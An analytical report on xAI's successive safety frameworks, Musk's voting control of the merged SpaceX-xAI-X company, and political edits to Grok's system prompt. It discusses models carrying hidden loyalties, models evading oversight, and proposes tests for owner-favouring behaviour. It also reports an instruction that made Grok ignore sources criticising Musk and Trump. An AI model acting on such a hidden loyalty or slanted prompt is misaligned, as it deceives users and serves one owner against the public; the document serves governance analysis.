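Four more of the draft's limits were based on attempts to measure a model's preferences. Researchers can have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, estimate from its choices how much it values each one, and check whether it prefers outcomes that give it more power. The draft suggested a correlation below 0 between the value Grok placed on an outcome and the coercive power it gained, meaning that Grok would tend to value an outcome less the more coercive power it gained. For non-coercive power,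 the draft suggested a correlation below 0.5. These limits also disappeared in August. They were the closest any version came to treating the pursuit of power as a danger, and they covered only pursuit by the AI.

### What xAI dropped and added in June 2026

In June 2026 xAI removed both remaining limits and stopped naming the tests it would use. It wrote that it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk and accepts a model only when the remaining danger is low enough, with a safety margin. It did not publish the tiers, though they may be in a fuller document, because signatories of the EU Code give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework and can publish a summary. Still, the public lost two weak but checkable promises, and without them an outsider could not have noticed a breach like the one in August 2025.

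xAI also dropped its promise that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework and would have protection from retaliation. It now mentions "employee escalation" as one way to learn of incidents, without repeating that protection. California law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, so the change may matter little in those cases. It could matter more for an engineer who objects to an instruction from the top that does not threaten mass casualties. In the argument of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, employees who can refuse or report are one of the main obstacles to a leader's misuse of AI.

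The June version also dropped the passages on outside review. In the earlier versions, xAI said it "may" publish reviews of how well it had followed its own framework and "may" give unredacted versions to qualified outside testers or government agencies, but it did not commit to either.

Some of the changes made the framework stronger. Until December 2025 xAI reserved the right to release a model despite a bad test result if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. In June it removed that passage and wrote that it would develop, use or release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. It also committed to fully assessing its frontier models at least once a year and to reporting to authorities any incident that the law requires it to disclose. But xAI would still judge the risks itself, and it did not say which person or committee would do so.

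### The passages closest to xAI's own power

The first three versions of xAI's framework had a section called "Operational and Societal Risks". It was a natural place to discuss a developer's influence, but it never explained what xAI meant by a societal risk. Instead, it listed remedies, including publishing information, getting outside review, preventing theft of xAI's models, and exploring "truth-seeking" tools to help people sort through inaccurate or biased material. Such tools could be useful, but if millions of people relied on one, its developer would have considerable influence over what they believed.

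xAI dropped the section from the June framework, where it wrote that harms might affect "society as a whole", a phrase it took from EU law. In context, the phrase describes who might suffer from the four listed dangers, though read alone it is broad enough to include one man's control of a powerful AI system. xAI called the four dangers the "principal pathways" to severe harm. For example, a population could suffer because a terrorist used Grok to make a weapon. xAI added that it might identify other risks for a particular model, so the framework doesn't rule out examining xAI's own power, but it doesn't commit the company to doing so.

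Every version of xAI's safety framework allows the company to restrict Grok's full abilities to trusted parties, partners and government agencies, in order to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. Other developers do the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, as one of the systems that developers thought too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Giving everyone such a system at once would probably be worse than restricting it.

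Restricting access also creates what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call exclusive access, in which a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. xAI decides whom to trust, and it gives no rule for what its trusted partners, or its own leaders, may do with the full system. The framework treats governments as partners or, when they are hostile, as attackers. It does not consider that a government xAI supplies might use Grok against its own citizens. This omission matters in practice because xAI actively seeks defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute.

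**Internal use.** Until 2026 xAI proposed to measure how much of its own code its models wrote, along with other signs that AI was automating its research. The AI Lab Watch critique gave it some credit for this plan. In December xAI added that it would check for catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before using a model widely inside the company. These measures could show outsiders how fast xAI was moving and how much human cooperation its research still needed, but not what its leaders used the models for. A project to help a politician, for example, might account for a tiny share of the company's code.

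In June xAI dropped the plan to measure AI-written code. It would now consider a new evaluation if using a model in "xAI's systems" materially increased risk, and its rule about acceptable risk covers internal use. It would still assess only the four risks on its list.

Earlier versions of xAI's framework aimed to stop a motivated thief without state support. The June version is the first to mention insider threats, and it also adds attackers with state support. It therefore treats people inside xAI as possible wrongdoers, and the EU Code's definition of an insider threat even includes senior management. But that definition concerns hostile acts, such as stealing or sabotaging a model.

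An xAI engineer who copied and sold Grok's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would plainly be an insider threat. But if the company's owner told the same engineer to retrain Grok to favour the owner's allies, and the engineer obeyed, nobody would have stolen anything or exceeded their authority. xAI's access controls would be working as intended, because they check whether a person has permission, and the owner can grant it. An executive who planted a hidden loyalty in Grok might count as a hostile insider if the company hadn't approved it, but probably not if it had.

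In the August and December 2025 versions of its safety framework, xAI counted Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage because people could see Grok's replies and complain about them, and xAI could respond quickly. This is partly right, since a public mistake is easier to notice than one in a private conversation. But Musk controls both Grok and X, so he could also influence how far those complaints spread. None of the framework's versions mentions this.

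### Control by whom?

xAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not ask which people have that ability. Personal control is a different problem, and solving the first one can make the second worse. A model that resisted its developer's orders would be dangerous in one way, while a model that carried out every order from a single owner would be dangerous in another, and only the first would count as a loss of control.

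In 2025 xAI wrote that it trained its models to obey an instruction hierarchy, in which a system prompt from the developer outranks a request from a user. This stops users from overriding Grok's safety rules, and it also means that the developer's instructions usually prevail. xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards and does not discuss how they might be misused, although changes to Grok's instructions have caused public disputes.

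A small change of wording in June suggests the same thing. In earlier versions, xAI wanted its models to comply with their "guiding principles", but it now wants them to comply with "their training". The change may have no practical effect, because xAI never set out the principles in its frameworks. But if it had, outsiders could have checked Grok's behaviour against them, whereas complying with training means doing whatever xAI has taught the model to do.

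Some of xAI's tests might still catch abuse by the company's own leaders. A model with a hidden loyalty has to deceive its users, so better tests for deception could help expose it. But MASK was designed to detect lies told under pressure, and a model could do well on it while concealing a loyalty that the questions don't cover.

### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation comes closest of the four domains to covering a developer's political power. The EU Code's definition covers models that enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It doesn't exempt the company that made the model, so it could apply if xAI deliberately trained Grok to mislead voters.

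xAI describes the danger more narrowly, as manipulative models "potentially being misused" in ways that cause large-scale harm. That wording suggests an outside user, such as a fraudster or a foreign propaganda agency, though it could include xAI's own staff. The framework is little help in deciding, because xAI discusses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control under separate headings but gives manipulation no such discussion. Nor does it list a safeguard specifically against manipulation.

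In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assessed harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside weapons and cybersecurity, before manipulation became one of the four official domains. The Grok 4.6 card, published in August after that change, has no section on manipulation. It covers cyber and biological abilities, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), refusals, mental health, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users).

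SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also lists a test of "Epistemic Bias", which is missing from the contents of the Grok 4.6 card. Judging by its name, the test might have helped show whether Grok slanted its answers. xAI may have continued both kinds of test without publishing the results, particularly as the EU Code requires signatories to send the AI Office a separate report on each model. But the public has the least evidence about the domain most relevant to xAI's influence.

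### What California and the EU require

California defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. As xAI quotes the law, a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
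- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Gradual or bloodless abuse of power would usually fall outside this definition. An owner who slanted a chatbot for years to help one party might change an election without killing anyone or causing any one distinct incident. Even a violent abuse could fall outside it. If an owner ordered a model to attack a rival's computers and closely supervised the work, the model would have meaningful human oversight and would not have evaded its developer's control. The attack would therefore not fit the second or third part of the definition, though ordinary criminal law would apply. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

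New York and Illinois use the same basic definition of catastrophic risk in their frontier AI laws, according to the Future of Life Institute. A developer can therefore leave its own power out of its framework and still cover every risk that meets this definition.

xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code in 2025, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. In August 2026, about a month after xAI's newest framework took effect, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on the most capable models.

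Signatories must always assess the same four risks that xAI lists, and must also look for others. Appendix 1.1 of the chapter gives broad types of risk, including risks to public safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then more specific examples, including "concentration of power". A company must list possible risks with this material in mind, analyse them, and decide which are systemic, roughly meaning that they are large-scale and come from the abilities of the most advanced models.

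xAI committed itself to almost the same procedure in June. It wrote that it compiles a "taxonomy of risks", analyses their characteristics and identifies the systemic ones. The Code therefore gives xAI good reason to consider concentration of power, but it does not require the company to conclude that its own power is a systemic risk. xAI could argue that Musk's votes are a fact about a company and do not come from anything Grok can do. A critic could answer that one person's control over an AI developer is worrying precisely because of what its models can do, just as a thief's possession of Grok would be.

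Because xAI has not published its taxonomy, outsiders cannot tell whether it considered the question and rejected it or never considered it, though the AI Office could ask. The example in the Code is broader than Musk's situation, since it could refer to a government or several companies that together dominate an industry.

### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers about twice a year. For its July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in their own areas of expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score. xAI got a D for its safety framework and an F overall, with 0.65 points on a scale where a C is worth about 2. It ranked seventh of nine companies.

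The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave xAI a D overall, ranked it fourth out of eight, and gave its framework a D+. The overall grade has since fallen a lot. The small fall in the framework grade means much less, because the reviewers apparently graded nearly the same text both times. The July 2026 grading sheets still cite the August 2025 version, which was also xAI's latest when the previous edition appeared in December. The reviewers did not grade the June 2026 framework because they stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

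The assessment credited xAI with "some useful threat modeling" but criticized how it makes decisions, saying it "lacks a defined decision-making authority, and any advisory, audit, or oversight body". It considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding as a result. Of the assessment's points, this one bears most directly on personal control, since a framework with no independent decision-maker leaves the owner free to overrule his safety staff. The June version does not fix the problem. xAI says it assigns "risk owners" and has internal governance structures, but it doesn't say who can stop a release or whether Musk can overrule them.

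The institute bases its grades mainly on public information, so it can mistake a secretive company for a careless one, and xAI did not return its questionnaire for the July edition. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. One is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though that indicator does not count towards the framework grade.

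Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, used a more detailed method in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, and the median score was 18%. A framework that matched the best result on every criterion would have scored only 54%. By this standard, safety frameworks are generally poor across xAI's industry. This assessment is not fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's, which used SaferAI's criteria to organize its own evidence on frameworks.

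Neither set of scores measures how well a company guards against its own leaders. The Future of Life Institute grades company structure, and gave xAI an F for governance and accountability, but it acknowledges that its benchmarks do not capture some harms well, including concentration of power. A company could therefore improve its grade considerably without addressing the risk Musk has warned of.

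### Whether other developers leave out the same risk

The Future of Life Institute also summarizes other developers' frameworks, and none of those summaries lists misuse of AI by a company's own leaders as a main risk. The table shows the main risks that five American developers cover, and what the institute's reviewers and staff found about who can restrain each company's leaders.

| Developer | Main risks in its framework | Checks on the company's leaders |
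|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, sabotage and loss of control, automated AI research | An officer responsible for the policy, and some outside reviews |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself | A safety advisory group, which leaders can override |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Unclear which body could stop a release without the executives |
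| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | No stated power for the board over releases |
| xAI | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | No named decision-maker or oversight body |

xAI is therefore typical in the risks it leaves out. Its list is even slightly broader than Meta's or OpenAI's in one respect, because it includes manipulation. Its earlier threshold for catastrophic harm was also lower than OpenAI's, which refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI stands out more for how little it says about who can restrain its leaders, although none of the others has solved that problem either.

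A company may also address its power in a document other than its safety framework. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The promise is general and includes no test for compliance, and Musk has accused OpenAI of breaking it, but it shows that a developer can acknowledge the danger in writing. Musk's statements about his own power are also separate from xAI's framework.

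### Whether a safety framework is the right place for it

A defender of xAI could say that critics shouldn't expect these frameworks to cover an owner's power, because companies designed them for hazards that they can find by testing a model. Engineers can test whether Grok helps a novice make a virus, but not whether Musk would abuse his position. Shareholders, courts, regulators and voters are supposed to restrain owners, and a promise that an owner writes for himself may do little to restrain him. This also explains how so many developers could leave out the same risk without each hiding something.

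The defence is right that a safety framework cannot replace corporate governance or law, but xAI's frameworks already cover much more than model tests. They describe security, incident reports, staff responsibilities and which customers may use the full system. They could easily include rules about who may change Grok's instructions and what xAI's leaders may do with an unreleased model.

Parts of the risk can also be tested. xAI could hire outsiders to look for hidden loyalties in Grok. It could also repeatedly ask Grok to do something improper, such as plan the secret surveillance of journalists, and vary only who appears to be asking. If Grok refused a stranger 95 times out of 100 but xAI's chief executive only 40 times, that would be evidence that Grok serves its owner against everyone else. Such a test could miss a well-hidden loyalty, but developers still run tests for biological weapons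 risks even though those can miss things too.

A written promise would have some value even though Musk could later change it. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If xAI wrote that two people must approve any change to Grok's system prompt, and then let Musk make one alone, the state could enforce the rule. xAI could delete the rule, but it would have to publish the new version, so people could see what it had removed.

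## What did the mergers with X and SpaceX bring under Musk's control?

Two mergers put an AI developer, a social network, a satellite internet service and the world's leading rocket launch provider into one company, and Musk has about 82% of its votes. Nobody can remove him as its head without his consent. SpaceX warns investors about his control, but xAI's safety framework doesn't mention it. The company dominates launches and satellites, but larger rivals lead it in AI models and social media. Since May 2026 it has also rented computing power to competing AI developers, which makes them stronger but gives Musk a way to weaken them at short notice.

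### xAI buys X

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought X, paying entirely in shares. Fortune (2025) reported that he valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting $12 billion of debt from $45 billion. At those valuations, X's owners received about 29% of the new company, XAI Holdings.

Musk already controlled both xAI and X, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) noted, so the price was not negotiated between independent parties. Outsiders could not check it either, because private companies do not have to publish their finances, as Ortutay's *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* (2025) pointed out. The $45 billion price was slightly more than the $44 billion Musk had paid for Twitter in 2022, which suited the investors who had helped him buy it. The price may still have been fair, since the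 AI boom had made a large supply of fresh human writing more valuable.

Musk wrote that the "futures" of xAI and X "are intertwined" and that he was combining their data and models. He also wanted to join xAI's technology to X's "massive reach". X carries about 350 million posts a day, which Grok can draw on in real time. xAI also gained an audience for its chatbot. By March 2026, about 117 million of the 550 million people who used X or Grok each month were using Grok's AI features, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stock market listing prospectus. X got AI features and an owner that could raise money far more easily than an indebted social network.

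Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X in all-stock deal* (2025) reported that Musk claimed more than 600 million active users for X at the time of the merger. He did not define "active", so his number may not conflict with the 550 million. But SpaceX gave the lower figure in a document that investors could sue over if it was false.

Much of the cooperation between X and xAI began before the merger, which mainly made it permanent. Grok had been available on X since 2023. While the companies were separate, X's other investors could have asked xAI to pay a market price for X's posts, or pressed X to sell them to OpenAI as well. They had less reason to do so once both companies' investors owned shares in the same company.

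### SpaceX buys xAI

The second merger, SpaceX's purchase of xAI, took effect on 2 February 2026 in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). SpaceX accounted for $1 trillion of that and xAI for $250 billion, according to ICTbusiness' *Musk Consolidates Assets; SpaceX Acquires xAI*. Ten months earlier, Musk had valued xAI and X together at $113 billion.

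Musk ran both companies, although Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Massive Merger Has Big Texas Ripples* (2026) reported that different law firms advised the two sides. In its accounts, SpaceX treats this merger and the earlier one as deals "between entities under common control".

Musk's stated reason for the SpaceX merger was that "in the long term, space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale." Data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and solar panels in a suitable orbit are almost always in sunlight. SpaceX could launch the computers itself and connect them through Starlink, its satellite internet service. It hopes to begin as early as 2028, but warns investors that the plan depends on unproven technology and may never make money.

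xAI also needed cash. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt, scant revenue and well-funded competitors. The prospectus supports that description. In 2025 the AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations on revenue of $3.2 billion. It also spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings, more than the rocket and satellite businesses combined. Starlink and related services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, which would have covered about 70% of the AI loss.

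The SpaceX merger could have been meant both to rescue xAI and to serve a space strategy, but the rescue matters more for Musk's personal control. An AI developer that loses billions of dollars a year has to keep persuading outsiders to fund it, and they can refuse or set conditions. After the merger in February 2026, xAI could draw on the profits of SpaceX's satellite business, which Musk also ran.

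### The listing and the purchase of Cursor

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at $135 a share (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026). It offered about 556 million shares to raise $75 billion, part of which it planned to spend on computing for AI. The buyers got about 4% of the company but less than 1% of the votes, because their shares carried one vote each and most of Musk's carry ten.

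Days after the listing, SpaceX said it would buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding assistant Cursor, for $60 billion (WTOP, 2026). In April, SpaceX had secured the right to either buy Anysphere or pay it $10 billion for working together. *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August and that few businesses had been using xAI's products.

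Cursor brought xAI customers and data. SpaceX told investors that programmers' prompts, and the way they revise code, would help it train Grok. X and xAI had similarly argued against Apple that whoever receives the most prompts can build the better model. Cursor gained computing power. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported that Cursor announced on the day the deal closed that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world".

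SpaceX paid for one of the largest technology acquisitions ever with shares carrying one vote each. At the listing price, it would have issued about 444 million of them, which would have reduced Musk's share of the votes only from 82.4% to 81.9%.

### How competition authorities treat such deals

It is unclear whether any competition authority examined the two mergers in depth. When SpaceX bought xAI, Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX Acquires xAI In Deal Reportedly Valuing Combined Company At $1.25 Trillion* listed regulatory review among the points still unclear. American law normally requires companies to notify the government before a very large merger, but it exempts many deals between companies that the same person already controls. That exemption may have applied, depending on how many votes Musk held in each company.

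The exemption makes sense where market power is the concern, because two companies under one owner were probably not competing hard. X, xAI and SpaceX also sold different things. A regulator could have asked whether X would deny its posts to other AI developers, or whether SpaceX might refuse to launch a rival's satellites. But X could have withheld its posts without a merger, and Musk already decided whom SpaceX served.

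The Cursor deal was different because Musk did not already control the company. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reported on the last steps the day before the deal closed, and The Next Web reported that approval came when SpaceX expected it. Such approval usually means only that an authority chose not to object. Anthropic and OpenAI already had strong coding tools, so SpaceX could reasonably argue that the purchase helped a weaker competitor catch up.

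### What the combined company holds

The sizes below come mainly from SpaceX's prospectus, with the computing, subscriber and Space Force figures from its second-quarter results, which Fortune (2026) reported.

| Asset | Size | Larger competitors |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 117 million monthly users of Grok's features (March 2026) | OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has at least 80% of the chatbot market by X and xAI's own count |
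| Computing centres | 1.4 gigawatts (June 2026) | Microsoft, which added over 2 gigawatts in the year to June 2025 alone |
| Social network | About 550 million monthly users of X and Grok (March 2026) | Facebook, with about 3 billion |
| Satellites | About 9,600, or 75% of all active satellites that can manoeuvre (March 2026) | None |
| Internet service | 12 million Starlink subscribers (June 2026) | Large cable and telephone companies |
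| Launch | Over 80% of the mass the world sends to orbit each year since 2023 | None |
| Coding tools | Cursor, bought for $60 billion | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Government work | Over $6 billion in Space Force contracts | The largest traditional defence contractors |

SpaceX's market power is therefore in space. In AI it is a strong challenger. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reported that many people rank it fourth, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. SpaceX believes it owns the largest data centre clusters for training AI. That can be true even though Microsoft has more total computing power, because a cluster is a single group of machines working on one task.

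The company's rocket and AI businesses would help each other much more if Musk is right about putting computers in orbit. SpaceX told investors that only it could build such a system at scale, and that control of "the physical stack" (chips, data centres and power) will determine AI's future. If orbital computing became the cheapest kind, other developers might have to buy launches from the owner of Grok or pay more for power on the ground. Musk would then have the kind of lead in resources he once feared at Google. If orbital computing fails, SpaceX's rockets will give Grok little advantage beyond the money they earn.

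**Work for governments.** The US government relies heavily on SpaceX for space transport. In 2025 the company launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. It also runs Starshield, a separate satellite network for American national security agencies.

The government depends much less on Grok. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same maximum. That September the federal government's purchasing agency agreed to a deal that let each department use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. In December the Pentagon said it would add Grok to an internal AI service that already offered Google's Gemini. These agreements gave xAI a foothold in government, and perhaps influence over how officials work,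 but none made xAI the government's only AI supplier.

Combining these businesses could still give Musk influence over the government. An agency that wanted to drop Grok could switch to another model, but it might hesitate to anger the person whose company launches its satellites. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk wrote that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. He withdrew the threat within hours, and it had nothing to do with AI, but it showed how quickly one person could put an essential public service in doubt.

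### Who can overrule Musk

SpaceX has two kinds of voting shares. Each Class A share, the kind the public can buy, carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. In the prospectus SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 849 million Class A and 5.22 billion Class B shares after the listing. That is 46% of all the shares, including 1.3 billion that he can vote but has not yet earned, and 82.4% of the votes. (Other counts range from 79% to 85%, depending partly on the date.)

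Holders of Class B shares also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of eight. Musk has about 92% of these shares. He can elect the remaining directors too, for as long as he has a majority of all the votes.

Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that officials who oversee large investment funds complained in a letter before the listing that "as a mathematical matter" he could lose his job only by voting against himself.

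Musk could keep this control even if SpaceX issued many new shares or he sold most of his own. Under the shareholdings his co-founders discussed for OpenAI in 2017, he would have lost his majority once outside investors bought new shares equal to 2.4% of the company. At SpaceX, outsiders would have to buy new Class A shares equal to about 76% of the enlarged company, and he would still elect most of the board. He could also sell about three-quarters of his own shares and keep a majority of the votes with only 12% of the company. With less than 4%, all of it in Class B shares, he could still elect most of the directors. He agreed not to sell any shares before 2027, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

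Stock exchange rules usually require a majority of independent directors, as well as independent committees to choose directors and set executives' pay. Companies are exempt when one person has most of the votes, and SpaceX told investors that it would use some of these exemptions. It must still have an audit committee of only independent directors. That committee can object to misleading accounts, but this role gives it no power over how Grok is trained.

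Shareholders can do little through the courts either. To sue Musk or the directors on the company's behalf, they must together own at least 3% of SpaceX, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing price and equal to about 70% of the shares in the offering. They also need 3% to put most proposals to a vote. SpaceX's rules bar jury trials and class actions, and send shareholder disputes to a specialised Texas court or, if that fails, to arbitration. SpaceX acknowledges that other courts may refuse to enforce some of these rules.

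SpaceX's share structure could also let a member of Musk's family inherit control of an AI developer, whatever Musk said about his children in 2017. Class B shares normally turn into one-vote shares when their owner transfers them, but SpaceX makes an exception for certain transfers within a family and to related entities. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) argues that if Musk died or became incapacitated, control would presumably go to his heirs or to the people who manage his trusts. The prospectus does not name these heirs or trust managers.

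Investors have good reasons to accept Musk's control of SpaceX. They knew the terms when they bought, and founders control other large technology companies, including Meta. His control also lets SpaceX pursue projects that may lose money for years, which is how it developed reusable rockets. These reasons do not apply to people who never bought shares but might suffer if he misused a powerful model.

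Musk is still limited by governments, which can fine SpaceX, withhold licences or prosecute crimes, and by his need for lenders, customers and engineers. But nobody inside the company has the formal power to overrule him, so an employee who thought an instruction was wrong could only try to persuade him, refuse, resign or report it to someone outside.

### Musk's control as a risk to investors and to the public

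SpaceX lists Musk's control among the risks of buying its shares. It warns that his votes "will limit or preclude your ability to influence corporate matters". It also says his interests may conflict with those of other shareholders, that he is free to compete with SpaceX, and that the company depends heavily on him.

SpaceX filed this version of the prospectus on 3 June 2026 and described Musk's control as a risk to its investors. xAI, which already belonged to SpaceX, put its newest safety framework into effect on 30 June. The framework covers risks to the public but does not mention Musk's control.

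Part of the explanation is legal. Companies must tell investors about important risks and can face lawsuits if they hide them, whereas no law clearly requires a safety framework to discuss who owns the developer. The warnings also concern different harms. SpaceX is telling shareholders that they may lose money or be outvoted, which is little evidence of whether Musk would order Grok to deceive voters. And since anyone can read the prospectus, xAI did not conceal his position. But it is hard to argue that one man's control is too vague or speculative to put in writing when SpaceX's lawyers described it in the prospectus in detail, with percentages.

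xAI once had a legal form that recognised interests other than its owners'. Musk set it up in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. Nevada company records show that it had given up this status by May 2024, about ten weeks after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. When his lawyers later told the federal court that xAI was a public benefit corporation, their description appears to have been out of date.

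Losing its benefit corporation status probably had little effect on Musk's control of xAI. A benefit corporation's directors can weigh the public interest against profit, but its shareholders still elect them, and outsiders can rarely enforce the stated purpose. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not by itself stop its leaders from misusing a model. The change matters more as evidence of how firmly xAI was committed to its public purpose, which it dropped within about fourteen months.

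### Renting computers to competitors

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 of the chips in its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month. Google signed a deal in June, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and so did the start-up Reflection AI. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection will pay $150 million a month through 2029, or up to $6.3 billion. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI to keep Google from dominating AI, was now selling Google computing power for training AI.

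AI revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.56 billion in the second, and new computing contracts brought in $1.6 billion of that, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In the third quarter it reached $7.56 billion and overtook Starlink's revenue, according to Gerut.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what the two companies had told regulators. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Starting in early 2027, either side can give 90 days' notice to end an agreement. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's".

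These sales spread power in one important way, by reducing the danger of exclusive access. SpaceX is giving competitors machines that it could have kept for Grok, and Reflection gets a chance to train models on equipment it could hardly afford to build. SpaceX also says that Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data, so the contract does not give Musk a claim on Claude. Unless he needed the money more, supplying xAI's strongest competitors would be an odd choice if he wanted only to make xAI dominant.

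But SpaceX told investors that the arrangement allows it to take capacity back from these competitors for its own projects. Ninety days is very little time to replace it. By SpaceX's estimate, the industry normally takes about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt data centre into operation, and even SpaceX's fastest project took 91 days. A customer that lost its capacity would have to rent elsewhere during what SpaceX described to regulators as a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity".

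This weakens the counterweight argument when it matters most. If Grok suddenly moved far ahead and SpaceX wanted every available chip to extend that lead, the other developers would most need computing power just when SpaceX had its strongest reason to take it away.

The harm this could do depends on the customer. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it would lose little beyond extra capacity. Anthropic would lose more, but it also buys computing from Amazon and Google. Reflection is probably the most exposed. AI companies often rely on competitors, and Musk objected to one such arrangement in 2023, when he warned that Microsoft might gain control over AGI through OpenAI. Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI than SpaceX has over Anthropic, because it was also a major investor and had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

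SpaceX depends on its customers as well. One customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic. SpaceX's operating profit that quarter was $2.8 billion. If the customer had left and the machines had stood idle, SpaceX would probably have made a loss, because most of a data centre's costs remain when nobody is using it. SpaceX has told regulators that it could "easily" find other customers. If that is right, Anthropic has less protection than the size of its payments suggests, because Musk could end the agreement without losing much money.

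## Has control over Grok and X been used to shape what people read?

Control over Grok and X has been used, at least in part, to shape what people read. In 2025 xAI rewrote Grok's instructions, sometimes soon after Musk had complained about an answer, and the changes moved many of its political answers to the right. X also showed Musk's posts to far more people in early 2023 than a chronological feed would have. There is less evidence that he personally ordered these changes. xAI blamed one Grok episode on an employee, another on an unauthorized edit, and others on old code or behaviour it had not foreseen. Outsiders can seldom check such explanations.

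### How a developer can change a chatbot's answers

A developer chooses a huge collection of documents, trains a model to predict their text, and then trains the model to act as an assistant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that people rank several answers to the same question, and further training makes the model favour the kind they ranked highest. Somebody has to write the rules for those rankings, including which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion.

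A developer can change a chatbot's answers faster by editing its system prompt than by retraining it, because a new prompt takes effect from the next conversation. Adding "treat newspaper reports as biased" could change answers for everyone, including people who had never mentioned newspapers. If the chatbot searches the web, its developer can also change the answers by telling it which sources to use or ignore. Filters can block a question or alter an answer before the user sees it.

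Users see only the finished answer, and Timoneda notes that even researchers usually can't tell which of these steps produced it. Users also can't see other people's conversations, so someone who gets a balanced reply about abortion has no way of knowing that a person with different politics got a partisan one.

### Two edits to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, an X user found that Grok's system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", VentureBeat reported. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone. He said xAI removed it once users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point", according to Fortune (2025).

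If Babuschkin was right, one employee made this change on their own. He also said the employee thought the change would help, so a company's staff may protect its owner's reputation without an order from him. The instruction did not work very well, since the same user soon got Grok to insult both Musk and Trump.

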